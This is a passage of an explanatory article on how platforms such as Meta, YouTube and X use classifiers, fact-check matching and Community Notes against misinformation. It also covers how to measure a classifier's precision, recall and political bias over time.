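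Readers don't seem to discount a warning because a machine produced it. McVerry (2026), in *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons*, reports a Penn State study in which 291 Americans trusted the two about equally and preferred some explanation to none. An explanation that cites a source at least gives readers some chance of noticing that the label is wrong.

### Copying verdicts and ranking posts

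Platforms have mostly avoided letting a classifier decide by itself that a new claim is false. A common approach is for people to judge a claim once and software to find the copies. According to Meta's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* report for the second half of 2025, after fact-checkers in the EU rate a piece of content, the company's software looks for near-identical versions and rejects ads that match.

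Matching is easier than detecting misleading content, because the software only has to decide whether two items are the same. It also scales well. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, adds up Meta's own reports and finds 49.34 million pieces of content in the EU with a fact-check label in 2025. But matching can't catch a claim that nobody has checked, and it can go wrong when the context changes, such as when someone reposts a doctored photograph to explain how it was doctored.

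Platforms have also used classifiers to decide which posts people check first. Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading* quotes a 2018 description of Facebook's system. The classifier estimated how likely a fact-checker was to call a post false, using signals such as whether the page had shared false news before, whether commenters seemed to disbelieve the post, and whether users had reported it. Facebook used these estimates to choose posts for its fact-checking partners, and it showed posts they rated false lower in people's feeds.

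Most of those signals are proxies, which are good enough for ordering a review queue. But fact-checkers' decisions on that queue also become the next set of training labels. If fact-checkers see only posts the classifier already flags, the new training data will never include the misleading posts it misses.

YouTube went further and acted on a classifier's scores without a verdict on each item. In January 2019 it announced that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules or could misinform people in harmful ways, such as videos promoting fake cures. Outside evaluators rated sample videos using written guidelines, and YouTube trained a model on their ratings to score the rest. The videos stayed on the site, where subscribers and people who searched could still find them. This fits the cost rule, since a wrongly classified video loses only some of its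 audience. That December, YouTube said that Americans were spending 70% less time watching such videos when they were recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to. The figure is YouTube's own, and if YouTube used the same classifier to count the videos, the figure leaves out any that the classifier missed.

### Company figures and leaked documents

Companies usually publish figures about the content they catch. Meta told the UK committee that it acted on about 1.1 billion fake Facebook accounts in the last quarter of 2025, and that its systems found 99.9% of them before any user reported them. This percentage is a share of the accounts Meta found, so it doesn't measure recall, which would also count the fake accounts that neither the systems nor users noticed.

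Documents that the former Facebook employee Frances Haugen disclosed in 2021 show how much the two kinds of figure can differ. According to the Wall Street Journal, a Facebook engineer estimated in 2019 that automated systems were removing posts accounting for only about 2% of hate speech views on the platform. Facebook objected that the estimate left out posts it had shown to fewer people without removing them. Hate speech is a different target from misleading content, but another leaked memo, from 2021, described the company's ability to detect comments expressing vaccine hesitancy as bad in English and almost non-existent in other languages.

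Meta now also publishes its precision, the share of posts it acted on that really broke its rules. According to Meta's *Precision* page, the company estimates this by sampling those posts and having people label them again. Two people may review the same sample, with a third to settle disagreements. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives a precision of about 91% on Facebook, meaning roughly one action in eleven was a mistake, and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of the year.

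Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives a much smaller figure, with less than 0.1% of the content people posted in one quarter of 2025 removed by mistake. The two figures are compatible because one is the share of mistakes among the posts Meta acted on, and the other is the share among everything people posted, which was hundreds of billions of items. Neither figure is specific to misinformation, because both cover all of Meta's rules, including those on nudity and violence, where a reviewer can often decide by looking at the post.

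### Meta's change of policy in the United States

In January 2025 Meta announced it would end its fact-checking partnerships in the United States and replace them with notes written by users. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had been making too many mistakes. In a video quoted by Global News, he said its filters would "require much higher confidence before taking down content". This means raising the threshold for removal, which should improve precision and lower recall.

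Meta changed its use of reduced ranking more drastically. Platformer, citing sources and an internal document, reported that Meta told its ranking teams to stop penalising misinformation altogether. It also reported that Meta had found in its own analyses that its classifiers could cut the reach of hoaxes by more than 90%. Meta declined to comment on the report. Publicly, it explained the change by saying it had been demoting too much content that its systems only predicted might break the rules.

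That may be true, but it is an argument for a higher threshold. Under the cost rule, dropping the penalty makes sense only if the harm of wrongly demoting sound posts outweighs the benefit of demoting misleading ones, even at the highest scores. Meta hasn't published a false positive rate for its misinformation classifiers, so nobody outside the company can check this.

Meta still removes some misinformation, but its *Community Notes PAO*, updated in June 2026, limits removal to content likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm or to interference with political processes. Leaving a misleading post up does the most harm in these cases.

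### What the notes have achieved

Meta's notes use X's scoring method. According to Meta's *Community Notes* page, a note does not affect how widely a post can spread. A fact-checker's "false" rating used to reduce a post's reach, so the American system has lost that penalty as well as a source of verdicts.

The programme has grown quickly. Buenos Aires Times' *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America* (2026) reports that in September 2025 Meta counted about 70,000 contributors and 15,000 notes, of which it had published about 900 (6%). A year later the company claimed 1.4 million contributors and more than 50,000 notes. It isn't entirely clear whether all 50,000 were published, but the current rate makes that plausible. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, collected 6,519 published notes from the month before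 the November midterm elections, and at that rate Meta would publish 50,000 in less than eight months.

A quarter of those notes were about US politics, and some corrected politicians, whose posts Meta's fact-checkers had not been allowed to rate. But many gave opinions or unnecessary context instead of checking facts.

Coverage of false posts looks much weaker than the totals suggest. In *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, Mantzarlis (2026) looked up the Instagram posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. Only 3.0% had a note, compared with 20.5% of the X posts the bureau had checked. Meta replied that it now labels twice as many posts a day as it did under the old US programme, and that its notes are newer than X's.

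Both can be true, because volunteers choose different posts from professionals. The 3.0% is the closest published figure to recall for Meta's notes. It comes from one bureau, which probably picks subjects that raters find it hard to agree on, so recall over all misleading posts could be higher. Recall could also be lower, because it is easier to write a note about a post that AFP has already debunked than about one that nobody has checked.

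Mündges compares Meta's 50,000 American notes with the 49.34 million labelled items in the EU. The real gap is smaller than a thousand to one, because the EU is a larger market and the comparison sets notes against individual copies of posts. He attributes most of the gap to matching and writes that every copy of a post needs its own note, but according to Meta's page, the company can add a note to identical or nearly identical posts in the same app if enough contributors agree. That still requires a round of human votes, while software can apply a fact-check to matching posts in almost no time.

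### What platforms run in late 2026

In the United States, Meta now relies on Community Notes, along with removal in the most dangerous cases. In many other countries it still pays fact-checkers. According to the Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (March 2026), Meta may demote content that fact-checkers rate false, altered or partly false, stop recommending it and refuse it as advertising.

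The Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its decisions, doubted that Community Notes appear quickly or often enough to deal with harmful misinformation, though it did not evaluate the American programme. In September, Meta began testing notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America, where fact-checking continues for now. The Board then urged Meta to keep both, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026).

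X relies on its own notes, many of which AI programs now write. YouTube and TikTok have piloted similar features, according to Laprevotte. Meta has begun to use newer AI systems to enforce its other rules. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* reports that these systems found more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers, with over 60% fewer mistakes. These company figures are for a kind of content that a model can often recognise from the post itself, so they are weak evidence of how well the systems would detect misleading posts.

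### Monitoring a classifier in use

A threshold that suits one month's posts may not suit the next month's, so the platform has to keep measuring. Precision is relatively easy to measure, because reviewers can label a random sample of flagged posts every week, as Meta does across its rules. A sample of 500 posts is enough to measure a precision of 15% to within about three percentage points. It helps to label some posts daily, because a weekly sample could average out a brief problem. Meta reported that a bug more than doubled its false positives for a brief period in late 2025.

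To measure recall, a platform has to look for misleading posts that the classifier didn't flag. In the example, 1,000 of the 941,500 unflagged posts are misleading, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about one. Sampling heavily from the posts that scored just below the threshold is more efficient. Suppose reviewers label 2,000 of the 50,000 highest-scoring unflagged posts and find 32 misleading ones, which suggests about 800 in that group. They also label 2,000 of the other 891,500 and find none. The second group could still contain up to about 1,300 misleading posts, so recall could be anywhere from 81% to 92%, even before allowing for the margin of error on the 800. The platform should report this range. It should also regularly send a few of these low-scoring posts to reviewers, because it would otherwise have no labels for the kinds of post that the classifier scores low.

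The platform then needs to break down the errors by topic and by political leaning. The fairest starting point is to compare the false positive rate, the share of sound posts wrongly flagged, on each side, because a difference in how many posts are flagged overall could just mean that one side posts more misleading content. A few hundred sound posts per group would reveal a gap like the one in the misinfo-general benchmark, where the rate was 21% for reliable right-leaning outlets and 7% for centrist ones, but reliably detecting a gap between 7% and 5% takes about 2,000 per group. The labellers should include people of different political views, or their labels may have the same bias the audit is meant to detect.

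Equal error rates don't guarantee fairness. If 1% of one side's posts and 4% of the other's are misleading, a classifier with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate on both will have a precision of 15% for the first side and 43% for the second. A larger share of the flags against the side that posts less misleading content will therefore be wrong. A platform can't equalise every measure at once when base rates differ, so it should decide in advance which gap matters most to it and publish that choice.

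Labels go out of date too, so developers should relabel a fixed sample of old posts perhaps every three months, and more often during an epidemic or an election. If the new labels differ from the old ones, the standard or the evidence has changed, and the model needs retraining even if the posts look the same. If the labels are stable but the model does worse on new posts, the posts have probably changed.

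Some of those changes will be deliberate. Publishers that lose readers because of reduced ranking have a reason to find out what raises their scores, and can change their wording or move to a new domain. If a publisher's scores fall while reviewers still find the same share of its articles misleading, it may be evading the classifier. The platform can also regularly repeat the paraphrasing test on recent posts that people have judged misleading. If paraphrasing lowers the scores sharply, publishers can evade the classifier by rewording their stories.
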